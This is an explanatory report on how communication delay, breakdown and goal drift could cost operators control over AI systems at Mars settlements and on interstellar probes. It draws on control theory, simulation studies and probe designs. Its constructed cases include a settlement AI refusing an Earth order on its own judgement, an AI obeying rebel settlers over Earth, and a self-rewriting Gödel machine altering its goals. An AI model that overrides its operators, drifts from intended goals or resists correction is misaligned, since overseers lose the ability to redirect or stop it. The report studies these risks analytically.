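# Loss of control over AI systems on other planets and in interstellar space

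## Artificial intelligence far from Earth and what it means to lose control of it

Spacecraft that travel beyond the Moon have to act without waiting for people, because a radio signal takes minutes or hours to reach them, and would take years to reach another star. Engineers deal with this delay through automatic safety routines and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI), meaning software that performs cognitive tasks such as recognising images, reasoning and making decisions. Proposals for settlements on Mars and probes to other stars would go much further, putting such software in charge of life support, construction or the exploration of a whole planetary system. Loss of control over such a system means that its operators, the people or bodies entitled to direct it, can no longer correct, redirect or stop it when they decide to. Nobody has yet built an AI-run settlement or launched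 a probe to another star, so evidence about the danger comes from the operation of present spacecraft, tests of AI systems on Earth, mathematical models and argument. These sources differ a good deal in strength.

### Distance and delay

Radio waves travel at the speed of light, about 299,800 kilometres a second, so the one-way delay, the time a signal takes from sender to receiver, is the distance divided by that speed. *Communication Delays, Disruptions, and Blackouts for Crewed Mars Missions* calculates the delay this way for crewed flights to Mars, using the straight-line distance from Earth at each moment. The last column below doubles the one-way delay to give the minimum loop delay, which is the time from an event at the distant site until a command sent in response arrives there.

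| Place | Distance from Earth | One-way delay | Shortest possible loop delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 384,000 km | 1.3 seconds | 2.6 seconds |
| Mars | about 55 to 400 million km | about 3 to 22 minutes | about 6 to 44 minutes |
| Voyager 1, November 2026 | 25.9 billion km | 24 hours | 48 hours |
| Proxima Centauri | about 40 trillion km | 4.24 years | about 8.5 years |

The signal delay to Mars varies because Earth and Mars circle the Sun at different speeds. At the average distance of 225 million kilometres, the one-way delay is about twelve and a half minutes. According to NASA, Voyager 1, the most distant object people have made, reached one light-day from Earth on 18 November 2026, after more than 49 years of flight. Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, is about 4.2 light-years away (Paul, *Voyager 1 is almost one light-day from Earth*). At Voyager 1's speed, the journey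 there would take some 75,000 years, so any serious interstellar design has to assume a much faster craft.

Real loops are longer than the table's minimum because ground equipment adds lag. Planners expect round trips of 5 to 14 seconds for the coming lunar missions, and people need time to think on top of that. When the Sun is between Earth and Mars, radio contact stops for nearly two weeks. NASA's *2025 Architecture Concept Review* (2025) treats both delays and blackouts as unavoidable on crewed Mars missions.

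### What spacecraft decide for themselves today

According to *Effects of Communication Delay on Human Spaceflight Missions*, a communication delay of between a few seconds and a minute makes it harder for ground controllers to catch a fast-developing problem in time. With delays of up to 40 minutes, as on a Mars mission, the crew has to make time-critical decisions and respond to vehicle failures by itself. A robotic probe has no crew, so its software has to make every decision that cannot wait for Earth.

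The decisions that probes and rovers make on their own are modest at present. *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (Hein and Baxter, 2018) describes probes that put themselves into a "safe" mode after a navigation failure, and Mars rovers that stop before an unexpected obstacle or back away from it. Rovers can also pick out rock formations of scientific interest and decide to analyse them. But when a machine encounters something truly new, it waits for orders from mission control.

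Voyager 1, for example, carries fault protection, an automatic routine that puts the spacecraft in a stable configuration and pauses normal work to give engineers time to find out what went wrong. On 18 and 19 October 2026, NASA's antennas received no signal from it. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory's *NASA’s Voyager 1 Conserves Power, Resolves Brief Communications Pause* (2026) reports that the signal returned on 20 October, before anyone had sent a command to fix the problem. Engineers found that one group of thrusters had gone offline and that their backups had switched on as programmed, but they had not yet established why contact failed. If they had sent a command when the first contact was missed, they would have seen its effect only about 48 hours later, around the time the signal returned anyway.

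On 8 and 10 December 2025, the Perseverance rover followed routes on Mars that had been planned by generative AI, the kind of model that produces text, images or plans after training on large amounts of data. For 28 years, human "drivers" at JPL had planned the routes of Mars rovers, marking waypoints usually no more than 100 metres apart. According to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), the team gave Claude, a model made by Anthropic, high-resolution images from orbit and data on the slope of the ground. The model identified bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, and generated a continuous path with waypoints. Engineers then ran the drive commands through a virtual replica of the rover, checking more than 500,000 variables, before sending them to Mars. Perseverance drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 metres on the second.

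Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, the developer's own account, describes the commands as written by an AI, which is compatible with JPL's version. The model planned the drive on Earth, where people could inspect the plan and reject it before it was transmitted, and the rover's flight software carried it out on Mars. The model took over a planning task from people, but operators on Earth kept the authority to approve the plan. Matt Wallace, who manages JPL's exploration systems office, would also like to see intelligent systems on board rovers, helicopters and drones, as part of the groundwork for a permanent human presence on the Moon. If planning moved on board, operators would have less opportunity to check each plan in advance, or none.

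### Designs for probes that would act alone

Hein, an engineer at the Initiative for Interstellar Studies, and Baxter, a science-fiction novelist, sort future interstellar probes into four types by purpose. All four exist only as designs, and the most advanced require AI that did not exist when Hein and Baxter wrote.

The *Explorer* is the closest to present practice. It would carry out a science mission that people had defined before launch, in a star system already surveyed by telescope. On the way it would correct its course, maintain itself and deal with faults. On arrival it would enter orbit, release smaller sub-probes and prioritize their competing demands, for instance when several need the communication link. It might manufacture spare parts, but it would follow stored instructions to do so.

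A *Philosopher* would set its own research programme. It would detect unexpected phenomena, form hypotheses, and design and run tests, within limits such as rules against contaminating other worlds. It might also use local material to build sub-probes or copies of itself to travel to further stars.

The *Founder* would carry out large-scale construction. It would find and process raw materials, design and build a habitat fit for people, and perhaps alter the conditions of a whole planet. In one version, it would arrive with frozen embryos or genetic data and raise the first generation of settlers without human adults. It would decide for itself whether to build colonies in open space or on a planet's surface.

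Finally, the *Ambassador* would handle a first meeting with an extraterrestrial intelligence. Its options would include observing, making contact, withdrawing and destroying itself. It would follow a protocol debated in public before launch, since getting an answer from Earth during a conversation would take years.

The paper's list of tasks shows how much more the later types have to do alone. The Explorer needs two of the listed abilities, recognising images and recognising patterns in signals. The Philosopher needs four, the Ambassador six and the Founder nine. The count understates what a Philosopher might need, because the list assigns finding resources and construction only to the Founder, although in the text a Philosopher can build replicas of itself from local material. A Philosopher that did this would need much of the Founder's industrial skill.

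Hein and Baxter also compare the probes by a formal measure of general ability, which they take from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel:

$$\Pi(\pi) = \sum_{\mu, g, T} \nu(\mu)\,\gamma(g,\mu)\,V^{\pi}_{\mu,g,T}$$

Here $\pi$ is the AI system, $\mu$ an environment, $g$ a goal and $T$ a span of time. $V$ is the degree to which the system can expect to achieve the goal in that environment, and $\nu$ and $\gamma$ are weights for how likely or important each environment and goal is. A system that scores 0.2 on each of two goals in one environment gets the same total, 0.4, as a specialist that scores 0.4 on one. The Explorer's total falls towards zero as its surroundings become less like the solar system. This result follows from the paper's initial assumption that a pre-trained system scores almost nothing in unfamiliar conditions. The assumption now looks too severe given later general-purpose models,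 but it is unclear by how much, because no one has tested them anywhere as unfamiliar as another star's planets.

The paper considers using a Gödel machine for the Philosopher. This theoretical program may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the change will increase its expected reward. It could adapt to unforeseen conditions and even alter its own goals. Hein and Baxter leave as an open research question how anyone can be sure the system will not take harmful actions if it can change the function that scores its success. The proof requirement does not answer this question, because a proof that a change raises the machine's score does not show that the operators would approve of the change, unless the score captures everything they care about.

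Two engineering details also affect control. A probe with computing power comparable to the human brain would need so much electricity that the paper's generic design keeps the main AI switched off between the stars and starts it only near the target, where starlight can power it. Simpler systems would therefore run the craft for most of the voyage, and the capable AI would begin work when the communication delay with Earth is greatest. The paper also calls for testing before any launch and suggests trials for each task, from asteroid mining to translating artificial languages, but none of these trials tests whether the AI would accept correction while doing the task.

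An earlier scheme, in *Artificial Intelligence Probes for Interstellar Exploration and Colonization* (Hein, 2016), classified AI systems by how they are built. It distinguished specialised software, emulations of a human brain, general AI designed from scratch, and groups of cooperating or competing agents. Hein was concerned with mass, power and heat, and remarked that the nature of the AI mattered little at that stage of the design. That is reasonable for estimating the size of a radiator, but the type of AI matters much more for control, because specialised software with fixed objectives and a colony of competing agents could go wrong in different ways.

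### What counts as losing control

Whether operators have lost control of a system depends on what they are able to do. They are still in control if they could stop the system but choose not to. If they have never tried to stop it, they may have lost control without knowing. Delay alone does not amount to loss of control. If a probe at Proxima Centauri carried out every order 4.24 years after it was sent, its operators would still control it, but so slowly that their control might be of little use in an emergency.

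Operators can lose control of a system because it breaks down or because it goes rogue. A system breaks down when it stops working as designed, for example because a receiver fails, a memory decays or a thruster jams. It goes rogue when it works competently toward ends that its operators did not intend and would stop it from pursuing if they could. A habitat computer has broken down if it lets the air run out because a sensor has died, but it has gone rogue if it diverts the air supply to a factory because it has come to rate output above everything else. In the rogue case, the better the hardware works, the worse the outcome.

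Drift is gradual change in a system's goals or behaviour through learning, updating or copying, whatever the outcome. Hein and Baxter imagine an AI that visits one star system, learns from it, and then transmits itself at light speed to a probe at another star, adapting a little at each stop. Some of this adaptation is intended, but it could also lead the AI by small steps to priorities that no operator would have accepted at launch. Damage can have a similar effect. In Vernor Vinge's story "Long Shot", which Hein and Baxter discuss, failing components make a ship's AI forget its primary mission. This is breakdown rather than drift, because the cause is decay.

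Losing contact with a system is different from losing control of it. Operators monitor a system through the radio downlink and change what it does through the uplink. Voyager 1 has had trouble with the downlink since 14 November 2026, when its usable data stopped, although the carrier signal, the plain radio wave that normally carries the data, still arrives. According to IBTimes UK's *NASA's Voyager 1 Hits Historic One Light-Day Milestone*, engineers can infer from the carrier alone that one computer is keeping the antenna pointed at Earth and that the transmitter works, so they suspect a separate computer that prepares the data. Tangermann (2026), in *Voyager 1 Communication Fails Right as It Hits a Full Light-Day*, reported that the data had not returned by 2 December. A similar failure in November 2023 cut engineers off from the data, but they kept enough control to repair the fault and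 restored normal science operations by June 2024. It is not known whether they will be able to repair the current one.

### Three constructed cases

The definitions look tidy until someone applies them. The following cases are inventions, chosen because each one pulls two of the terms apart.

Suppose an Explorer has reached Proxima Centauri and stopped transmitting, but is still surveying the planets exactly as its builders planned. If only the transmitter has failed, operators on Earth still have control, because the probe will follow their orders even though they can't confirm that an order worked. If the receiver has failed, no order will take effect, and the operators have lost control through breakdown, even though the probe does nothing anyone would object to. A probe might also stop transmitting because it is pursuing some aim of its own. All three situations look identical from Earth.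 Good behaviour would not show that the operators still had control, since a system can keep doing the right thing after everyone has lost the power to make it do anything else.

The second case takes place in a Mars settlement when the one-way signal delay is 20 minutes. At noon a fire starts in a storage module. Earth operators see it at 12:20, deliberate for ten minutes, and order the settlement's AI to let the air out of the module. When the order arrives at 12:50, the fire is already out, smoke has filled the living quarters, and six people have taken refuge in the storage module. The AI refuses to open the valves.

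The refusal serves the Earth operators' own goal of keeping the settlers alive, and they would withdraw the order if they could see the module, so this is not rogue behaviour. Whether they have lost control depends on why the AI refused. If the operators had specified beforehand that an order lapses when the facts behind it change, the AI is following their instructions, and a new order that took account of the refugees would still bind it. If the AI refused on its own judgement and would refuse any later order it disagreed with, the operators can no longer redirect it and have lost control, even though the refusal kept six people alive.

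A system with bad aims could also report that an order was out of date, so the good result is not a reason for comfort. Operators on Earth would need at least another 40 minutes to ask a question and get a reply, and longer to investigate, while the settlers could look through the module's window. Local operators can therefore distinguish a sound refusal from a false one far sooner than operators on Earth can, provided they have the authority to act on what they see.

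In the third case, the settlers declare independence. Earth orders the AI to lock them out of the power station, the settlers order it to ignore Earth, and it obeys the settlers. The AI has not malfunctioned, and its goals have not drifted. To the government on Earth, it is pursuing goals that the government did not intend and would stop it from pursuing if it could, which exactly fits the definition of rogue behaviour. To the settlers, it is fully under control. If it had obeyed Earth, these judgements would be reversed.

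The disagreement is about who counts as an operator, so inspecting the software could not resolve it. The definition refers to those *entitled* to direct a system. Law and politics determine who is entitled, and a declaration of independence is meant to change that. Whether anyone has lost control therefore depends on whose control is meant. This is also true in less dramatic cases, such as when mission planners give a Mars crew authority over time-critical decisions. Earth operators then give up some of their control on purpose, and nobody would call that a failure.

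Arthur C. Clarke's *2001: A Space Odyssey* contains the same ambiguity. As Hein and Baxter retell it, the ship's computer HAL knew the true purpose of the voyage and had to conceal it from the two pilots on duty. It also had instructions to continue alone if the crew were incapacitated and contact with Earth was lost. The strain of the deception caused it to break down. To the pilots, HAL was out of control, even though some of its conduct was what the people who wrote the secret instructions had asked for. The story is fiction and proves nothing about real systems, but even a system without advanced technology could have two sets of operators whose instructions conflict, with only one set aware of the conflict.

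The operators of an interstellar probe would also change during its flight. Voyager 1, launched in 1977, has already passed from one generation of engineers to the next within a single agency. A probe to another star might outlast the agency, or the state that paid for it. An order reaching Proxima Centauri would come from whoever controlled the transmitter more than four years earlier. If successors replaced those people the day after they sent the order and countermanded it immediately, the probe would still act on it for a day before the correction arrived.

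## What communication delay does to remote control

Communication delay hinders operators on Earth in three ways. They see the distant site as it was some time ago, their commands reach a site that has since changed, and the problem may grow in the meantime. All three played a part in the hypothetical case of the fire in a Mars storage module.

Each of these effects needs a different remedy. Operators can compensate for outdated information by predicting what has happened since. If circumstances might change before a command arrives, they can attach a condition to it, such as "let the air out only if the module is empty". Neither remedy stops a leak or a fire from growing and becoming harder to deal with before the command arrives, even if operators predict its growth perfectly.

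### Growth during the loop

Suppose that some quantity doubles in a time $D$, and that the loop delay is $L$. Before any response from Earth can take effect, the quantity multiplies by

$$G = 2^{L/D}$$

For Proxima Centauri, $L$ is at least 8.48 years, so a process there that doubles every year grows by a factor of $2^{8.48}$, or about 357, before the first command reaches it. If people on Earth spend a year debating what to do, the factor doubles to about 714. When Mars is farthest from Earth, the loop takes at least 44 minutes. In that time, a process that doubles every ten minutes grows about 21-fold, while one that doubles every day grows by about 2 per cent. These growth figures, like the other worked figures for particular places below, are this report's own calculations.

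How much a fault grows before operators can respond depends on the ratio of the round-trip signal delay to the fault's doubling time, so a long delay is not always worse than a short one. A fault at Proxima Centauri that doubled once a century would grow by only 6 per cent during the round trip, while a fault on the Moon that doubled every two seconds would more than double in a round trip of 2.6 seconds. The formula also assumes steady growth, which rarely lasts long in real processes. A fire, for example, eventually runs out of fuel or oxygen, but it may first destroy everything the operators wanted to save.

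The growth factor also indicates how much spare capacity the distant site needs. If its pumps can handle a leak a hundred times the original size, but the leak has grown 357-fold by the time the right order arrives, the order is too late to help. Stein (2003), a control engineer who worked on unstable aircraft, lists it as a basic fact that feedback can stabilize unstable systems only locally. A large enough disturbance pushes them beyond what the controller can correct.

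### How fast a process Earth could hold steady

Operators would normally send a stream of corrections rather than a single command. Control theory, the mathematics of steering systems by feedback, sets limits on what such a stream can achieve. The simplest kind is proportional feedback, in which a larger observed deviation brings a stronger push against it. If $y$ is the deviation, $p$ its natural growth rate, $k$ the strength of the correction and $\tau$ the loop delay, then

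$$\dot{y}(t) = p\,y(t) - k\,y(t-\tau)$$

Without delay, any correction stronger than the growth rate brings the deviation back to zero. A delayed correction responds to the deviation as it was a time $\tau$ ago. If Earth ran the cooling of a Mars habitat this way, the habitat would get too little cooling while the temperature was climbing and too much after it had come back down, because the orders would be based on old readings. The air would become too cold, and the orders to reduce the cooling would arrive just as late. If the correction is too strong, each swing is larger than the one before.

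Growth thus sets a minimum strength for the correction, and delay sets a maximum. Kunisch and Rodrigues (2025), in *Stabilization of nonautonomous linear parabolic equations with inputs subject to time-delay*, work out when there is any room between them. The paper deals with equations like those for the spread of heat and does not mention spacecraft, but it includes this one-variable example. The loop settles only if

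$$\tau < \frac{\arccos(p/k)}{\sqrt{k^2-p^2}}$$

When $k$ is barely larger than $p$, the right-hand side is close to $1/p$, and it falls towards zero as $k$ increases. So no correction can work, whatever its strength, unless $p\tau < 1$. A process growing at rate $p$ doubles in about $0.69/p$, so its doubling time must exceed about $0.69\tau$, which is about 30 minutes for Mars at its farthest and 5.9 years for Proxima Centauri. These limits apply to the weakest correction that can still work. If the correction is twice as strong as the growth, the minimum doubling time for Mars rises to about 50 minutes.

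More complex controllers can tolerate longer delays. Middleton and Miller (2007), in *On the Achievable Delay Margin Using LTI Control for Unstable Plants*, studied linear time-invariant controllers, which apply the same linear rule at all times but can use past measurements in complex ways. They required a single controller to work for every delay from zero up to some maximum, which is finite for any process that grows by itself or oscillates without dying down. Ringh, Karlsson and Lindquist (2018), in *Lower bounds on the maximum delay margin by analytic interpolation*, give this maximum as $2/p$ when a single quantity grows steadily. This halves the shortest manageable doubling time to about $0.35\tau$.

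Few engineers would want to operate near that limit. Middleton and Miller warn that the controller they use to approach it may tolerate other errors poorly, and they do not offer it as a practical design. In the lecture slides *Feedback Fundamentals*, Åström (2020) uses the much stricter requirement $p\tau < 0.33$, or a doubling time of at least $2.1\tau$. The table applies all three limits to the loop delays of the places discussed so far.

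| Place | Shortest loop delay | Shortest doubling time, proportional feedback | Shortest doubling time, best linear time-invariant controller | Shortest doubling time, Åström's practical rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 2.6 seconds | 1.8 seconds | 0.9 seconds | 5.5 seconds |
| Mars at its farthest | 44 minutes | 30 minutes | 15 minutes | 92 minutes |
| Voyager 1 | 48 hours | 33 hours | 17 hours | 4.2 days |
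| Proxima Centauri | 8.48 years | 5.9 years | 2.9 years | 18 years |

Åström illustrates his rule with a stick balanced upright on the hand. Short sticks fall faster than long ones, so they leave less time to react. With a nerve delay of 0.07 seconds, a person needs a stick at least half a metre long, whereas a camera-guided machine with a delay of 0.02 seconds can balance one of four centimetres. When Stein tried this in front of an audience, he could balance a long stick, had more trouble with a shorter one and could not balance a very short one. By Åström's rule, someone on Earth could balance a pole on the Moon only if it were at least about 100 metres long, even though the Moon's weak gravity would make it fall more slowly.

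### Acting on a prediction

The limit $p\tau < 1$ applies to operators who respond to what they see. Operators could instead calculate what the state will be when their command arrives, and respond to that. Kunisch and Rodrigues prove that, with a perfect model and perfect measurements, such a predictor makes the system behave exactly as it would without the delay once the first command has arrived.

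The length of the delay need not be a problem either, because astronomers know the distance to Mars precisely. Operators could also give each command an execution time, which would turn a varying lag into a fixed one. The $2/p$ limit would then no longer apply, because it is for a controller that must handle a range of delays.

Prediction fails when the model or the measurements are wrong. In the first case Kunisch and Rodrigues consider, operators calculate a plan once and carry it out without correction, so any small error at the start grows at the natural rate of the process. Their own method prevents this runaway growth by repeatedly measuring and predicting afresh. It guarantees that the deviation ends up within a margin proportional to the remaining error in the estimate, but not that it returns to zero.

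For a distant system that margin could be large. If 100 kilograms of algae were fouling the cooling system of an outpost at Proxima Centauri, and the amount doubled every year, there would be 35.7 tonnes by the time the operators saw the problem and their command arrived. If they knew the growth rate exactly but estimated the starting amount as 99 kilograms, the treatment they calculated would remove 99 per cent of the algae and leave 357 kilograms, over three times the original amount. To leave less than 100 kilograms, their estimate would have to be within 0.28 per cent of the true amount.

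Errors in the estimated growth rate do more damage. If the true doubling time is 10 per cent longer than the operators believe, the algae have grown 209-fold instead of 357-fold. If it is 10 per cent shorter, they have grown 686-fold, and a treatment sized for the expected amount is enough for only about half of them.

Åström's slides reach the same figure in a different way. Feedback reduces some disturbances and amplifies others, depending on how rapidly they vary. For a process with growth rate $p$ and delay $\tau$, the worst amplification is at least $e^{p\tau}$, which equals the growth factor $2^{\tau/D}$. The loop is guaranteed to remain stable only if the relative error in the model is smaller than one divided by a closely related peak, which is also at least $e^{p\tau}$. For the algae, the guarantee covers only errors below 0.28 per cent at the most sensitive frequency. Predictive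 control can therefore avoid the limit on speed, but the accuracy it needs increases exponentially with the delay.

Stein also derives an exponential penalty from the range of frequencies over which the equipment responds reliably. He warns that more advanced design methods can hide such limits from the engineer but cannot remove them.

Accurate models are easiest to obtain where little changes between observations. JPL's engineers could check Perseverance's drives on a virtual replica because a parked rover and the rocks around it change little. Nobody could test a model of an outpost at another star against the actual outpost before relying on it, and every later comparison would use data more than four years old.

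### Calling back a probe

Suppose a probe leaves the solar system at a tenth of the speed of light, and its operators decide after ten years to recall it. It is then one light-year away. A radio signal gains on it at nine-tenths of the speed of light, so the order arrives $1/0.9$, or about 1.11, years later. The probe's acknowledgement needs another 1.11 years to reach Earth. A second craft, launched at the moment of the decision and travelling at a fifth of the speed of light, gains only a tenth of a light-year each year. It catches up after ten years, two light-years from home. A pursuer no faster than the probe never catches it. In general, a chase takes

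$$t = \frac{d}{w-v}$$

where $d$ is the lead, $v$ the speed of the probe and $w$ the speed of the pursuer or signal. All times here are as measured on Earth, and the calculation leaves out the time a craft needs to accelerate.

If a fault on board prompts the recall, news of it has to reach Earth first. A fault in year 10 becomes visible on Earth in year 11, when the probe is 1.1 light-years away. An order sent at once reaches the probe about 1.2 years later, for a loop delay of about 2.2 years. This is slightly more than twice the one-way delay at the time of the fault, because the probe has kept moving away. The faster craft, launched in year 11, would not reach the probe until year 22.

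At this speed the probe would reach Proxima Centauri after 42.4 years. The faster craft could get there first only if it left before year 21.2. Earth could send a radio order as late as year 38.2, but only in response to faults that had occurred by about year 34.7. No correction for a fault in the last 7.7 years of the voyage would reach the probe before it arrived.

A radio order will always reach a probe before a pursuing craft can, but it works only if the probe's receiver works and its software carries out the order. If either has failed, the operators have already lost control. A pursuing craft could act without the probe's cooperation, and some proposals would use "predator probes" in this way against runaway machines, but it too would have to make decisions years away from its operators. An expiry timer withdraws a machine's permission to act unless a valid message renews it. The timer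 travels with the machine, so it doesn't need to catch up.

### What crews and mission controllers did under delay

Space agencies have tested people under artificial delays for decades. NASA (2015) organised a meeting to compare results from tests going back to the Apollo missions. These included the undersea NEEMO missions, the Desert RATS field trials and a 520-day simulated flight to Mars. The studies show how people and procedures cope with delay, but they do not test the stability limits above, which describe idealised controllers.

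*Mars Mission Communication Delays and Impact on Mission Controller Performance* (2025) reports one of the largest effects. The study followed mission controllers, the ground staff who direct a crew, through normal conditions and emergencies in a 21-day simulated mission with a one-way delay of 20 minutes. They completed every real-time task but only 16.7 per cent of the delayed ones.

The study was exploratory, and the 16.7 per cent figure may come from very few tasks, since one task in six would give the same result. A completion rate also cannot show whether the controllers lost control of events or ran out of time. A task that needs three exchanges of 40 minutes each takes two hours in signal travel alone.

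Even delays much shorter than those to Mars cause problems. *Integrating Human-In-The-Loop AI to Tackle Space Communication Delay Challenges* (Mavrakis, Law and Shum) summarises research on the International Space Station in which 50-second delays caused stress among the crew and worsened their performance and mood. In simulated missions on Earth, delays also increased the workload and stress of ground staff. In some simulations, crews failed to acknowledge commands, so ground staff could not tell whether the commands had been lost or ignored. Astronauts who had worked under delay suggested more autonomy for the crew and fewer exchanges with the ground.

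These results may partly reflect what the crews were used to. According to *Effects of Communication Delay on Human Spaceflight Missions*, the space station relies on a large team of experts who command the vehicle and solve safety-critical problems in real time. Supplies can reach it fairly quickly, and the crew can leave. Tests that add a delay to procedures designed around this support measure how poorly those procedures handle delay. A crew with tools and training designed for delay might do better.

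Few studies have tested such designs. Karasinski (2025) reviewed 52 experiments and found 15 that were relevant to spaceflight and focused on the effects of delay. Eleven described the risk, and only four tried countermeasures. Most used delays suited to missions to near-Earth asteroids (about 50 seconds) or Mars. Only two papers studied delays of under 15 seconds, which apply to the Moon.

*Communication Delays in Cislunar Space*, a NASA laboratory study, tested one-way delays of roughly 4 to 12 seconds. Even these delays could prevent ground staff from helping in real time during a spacewalk, and results from Mars-like delays do not directly apply to these shorter ones. Research for ESA, the European Space Agency, confirmed that spoken conversation becomes less effective as the delay grows, over the range expected for lunar missions and the early part of a flight to Mars.

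Long simulations come closest to the conditions of a settlement, but their crews are small. *External Communication of Autonomous Crews Under Simulation of Interplanetary Missions*, for example, draws on two Russian-led isolation experiments of 17 and 120 days, each with six volunteers, and compares them with the earlier Mars-500 simulation. No crew can simulate a delay of years, so the only evidence for interstellar probes is mathematics and argument.

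### Why delay does not rule out control

Operators on Earth have controlled robotic missions to Mars for decades, so remote control is possible well beyond the Moon. *Opportunities and Challenges of Promoting Scientific Dialog* points out that these missions succeed with little bandwidth, intermittent contact and delays of several minutes. Being able to wait safely helps a rover more than a faster link would, since a rover that has stopped in front of a boulder can stay there overnight at little risk. Similarly, in control theory, Middleton and Miller note that a process that settles by itself tolerates any delay, if only because the controller can simply do nothing.

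Operators can manage a growing problem remotely if it grows slowly enough. By Åström's rule, operators on Earth could control a process at Proxima Centauri that took at least 18 years to double, provided that they and their successors kept correcting it. Salt might build up that slowly in a greenhouse's soil, but a punctured greenhouse would lose air too fast for them to respond.

For faster processes, operators can send instructions ahead of time and let a machine at the site apply them. Mavrakis and colleagues describe AutoNav, a navigation system that NASA first used on the Deep Space 1 probe and later refined for rovers such as Perseverance. Planners set the goals, and the software adjusts the route and reports back. Steering then depends on the onboard computer's reaction time rather than the signal delay. But somebody has to foresee the situations that the instructions cover, and unforeseen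 situations become more common the further a machine is from familiar conditions.

Mavrakis and colleagues propose filling some of these gaps with onboard AI that diagnoses faults and with "digital twins", which let a crew try out a repair on a virtual copy of the equipment. Their position paper does not report a trial.

People at the site can also respond to unforeseen situations with a loop delay of seconds. Experts on Earth can still help with decisions that can wait an hour for advice, such as which rocks to study next, but the crew has to deal with a torn glove at once. *Developing Future Deep-Space Telecommunication Architectures* describes an old disagreement among planners. Some thought that scientists on Earth could work with a crew on Mars, while others thought it was not worth trying and that the work could all be automated. A workshop in 1998 had imagined rotating teams of specialists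 who would interpret the data and help revise the crew's plans. The paper credits BASALT, a NASA programme of field tests, with showing experimentally that such collaboration can work.

All these arrangements leave the fast decisions to a person or machine on site, while Earth supervises. That works as long as the local controller goes wrong slowly relative to the delay. If a drift in its behaviour doubles every month, Earth has ample time to correct it on Mars but none at Proxima Centauri. A long delay also gives the controller a sound reason to rely on its own judgement, which makes it harder to say when it should defer to people. Stein adds that a controller stabilising an unstable process is itself critical, because the process goes out of control as soon as the controller fails. Earth could not step in, because a process slow enough to steer from Earth would not have needed a local controller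 to stabilise it.

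## Breakdown where nobody can make repairs

A machine that makes the fast decisions at a distant site has to keep working for the whole mission, and so does the equipment it runs. Faults accumulate over a long mission, and no mechanic can travel from Earth in time to fix them, so repairs have to happen on site. Many of the faults will be unforeseen, so repairing them requires a capable AI, but the AI's own hardware and software can also fail. Nobody has flown a craft that repairs itself in this way.

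### Spare parts and the machines that fit them

Suppose a craft needs all of its $n$ parts, and each part has an independent chance $p$ of lasting the voyage. The chance that nothing fails is then $p^n$. With 10,000 parts and a 99.99 per cent chance for each, that is about 37 per cent. With two million parts, it is practically zero, and about 200 parts will fail on average.

In the 1970s, members of the British Interplanetary Society designed an uncrewed interstellar probe in a study called Project Daedalus. According to Centauri Dreams' *Autonomy and the Interstellar Probe* (2013), T. J. Grant, who wrote the project's papers on computers and repair, set a goal that 99.99 per cent of components should survive to the end of the mission. The Apollo programme had roughly the same goal, and one of its flights did far better, with only two defects, or 99.9999 per cent survival. But Apollo flights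 lasted less than two weeks, whereas Daedalus was to fly for 50 years.

Grant calculated that replacing whatever failed could add as much as 739 tonnes to the probe. Repairing failed parts and reusing them would cut the spares to about 20 tonnes. The saving depends on two robots called wardens, of about five tonnes each, with a workshop on board. Grant warned that "simple failures are rare" and expected the wardens to meet kinds of damage they had never seen, in places they had never had to reach.

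One of Grant's examples shows why a list of repair instructions would not be enough. A warden finds a crack in a structural beam and welds a strengthening plate over it. The plate narrows the gap beside the beam, so the wardens can no longer reach some unreliable units behind it. The computer therefore has to predict how a repair will affect later ones, and choose another route to the units or another way to mend the crack. Hein and Baxter describe a similar problem in manufacturing. A probe that builds itself a larger telescope aperture may shift its centre of mass, burn more fuel to stay pointed, and wear out sooner.

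The wardens would break down too, so each has to be able to repair the other. Suppose, as an invented example, that a warden fails once in five years on average. Without repair, the chance that at least one of the two lasts 50 years is about one in 11,000. If the working warden can repair the broken one in a week, the mission fails only when the second breaks down during that week, and the chance of that in 50 years is about 7 per cent. This assumes that the two fail independently. If one failure in twenty comes from a flaw in their common design, such as identical software, and stops both at once, the chance of losing both rises to about two in three.

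Grant also let the ship's main computer override the wardens. This is sensible while the computer works, but a subtle fault could lead it to block the repair it needs. The wardens would therefore need to tell faulty orders from sound ones.

A mission can avoid most of these problems by giving up on repair and instead sending millions of cheap, tiny craft and accepting heavy losses. In the lecture slides *Hybrid AI for Interstellar Missions*, Ellery (2023), a space engineer at Carleton University in Ottawa, credits this approach to the physicist Philip Lubin and thinks it makes sense for today. If only one craft in a thousand arrived in working order, a fleet of 10,000 would still almost certainly include a survivor. This kind of redundancy suits a quick look at a planet, but it doesn't help people living in a habitat, who need their own air supply to keep working regardless of how many other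 habitats survive.

### What self-repair asks of an AI

Ellery assumes a large, expensive starship instead, and calls for more repair capability than Grant did. Experience with designs for servicing satellites suggests that robots handle standard plug-in modules best, but the ship would have to carry a stock of finished modules, which Ellery considers unrealistic. The ship would instead need a factory that could make any component on demand, including the factory's own parts.

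To keep the stores manageable, the slides propose about ten basic materials that together cover every function of a robotic spacecraft. Aluminium oxide, for example, has several uses. It is hard enough for cutting tools and withstands great heat, and an electrical process can turn it into nearly pure aluminium for frames, radiators and wiring. Most parts would come from 3D printers because machining wastes about 90 per cent of the material.

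The computer is the weak point. The slides list vacuum tubes for active electronics, which a small workshop could plausibly make from metal and glass, but present AI systems run on chips with billions of transistors each. Ellery includes computer hardware in what a fully self-replicating system would have to print, but a chip factory needs far more than a 3D printer and ten raw materials. In any near-term version of this design, the AI could therefore rebuild almost everything aboard except its own processors. Those would have to last the voyage or come from a stock of spares, and Hein and Baxter list protecting an AI from interstellar radiation among the neglected research problems.

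Ellery develops the argument about AI in "The state of hybrid artificial intelligence for interstellar missions", a paper in *Progress in Aerospace Sciences*. According to Universe Today's *Can the Computer for an Interstellar Mission Stay Sane?*, Ellery calls for "autonomicity" as well as autonomy. An autonomous craft can act without instructions, while an autonomic one can also reconfigure its systems around a failure, adjust them as the mission changes, repair damage and protect itself from its surroundings. Ellery considers existing methods largely adequate for navigation and control during the cruise, but exploring the destination would take something close to human ability.

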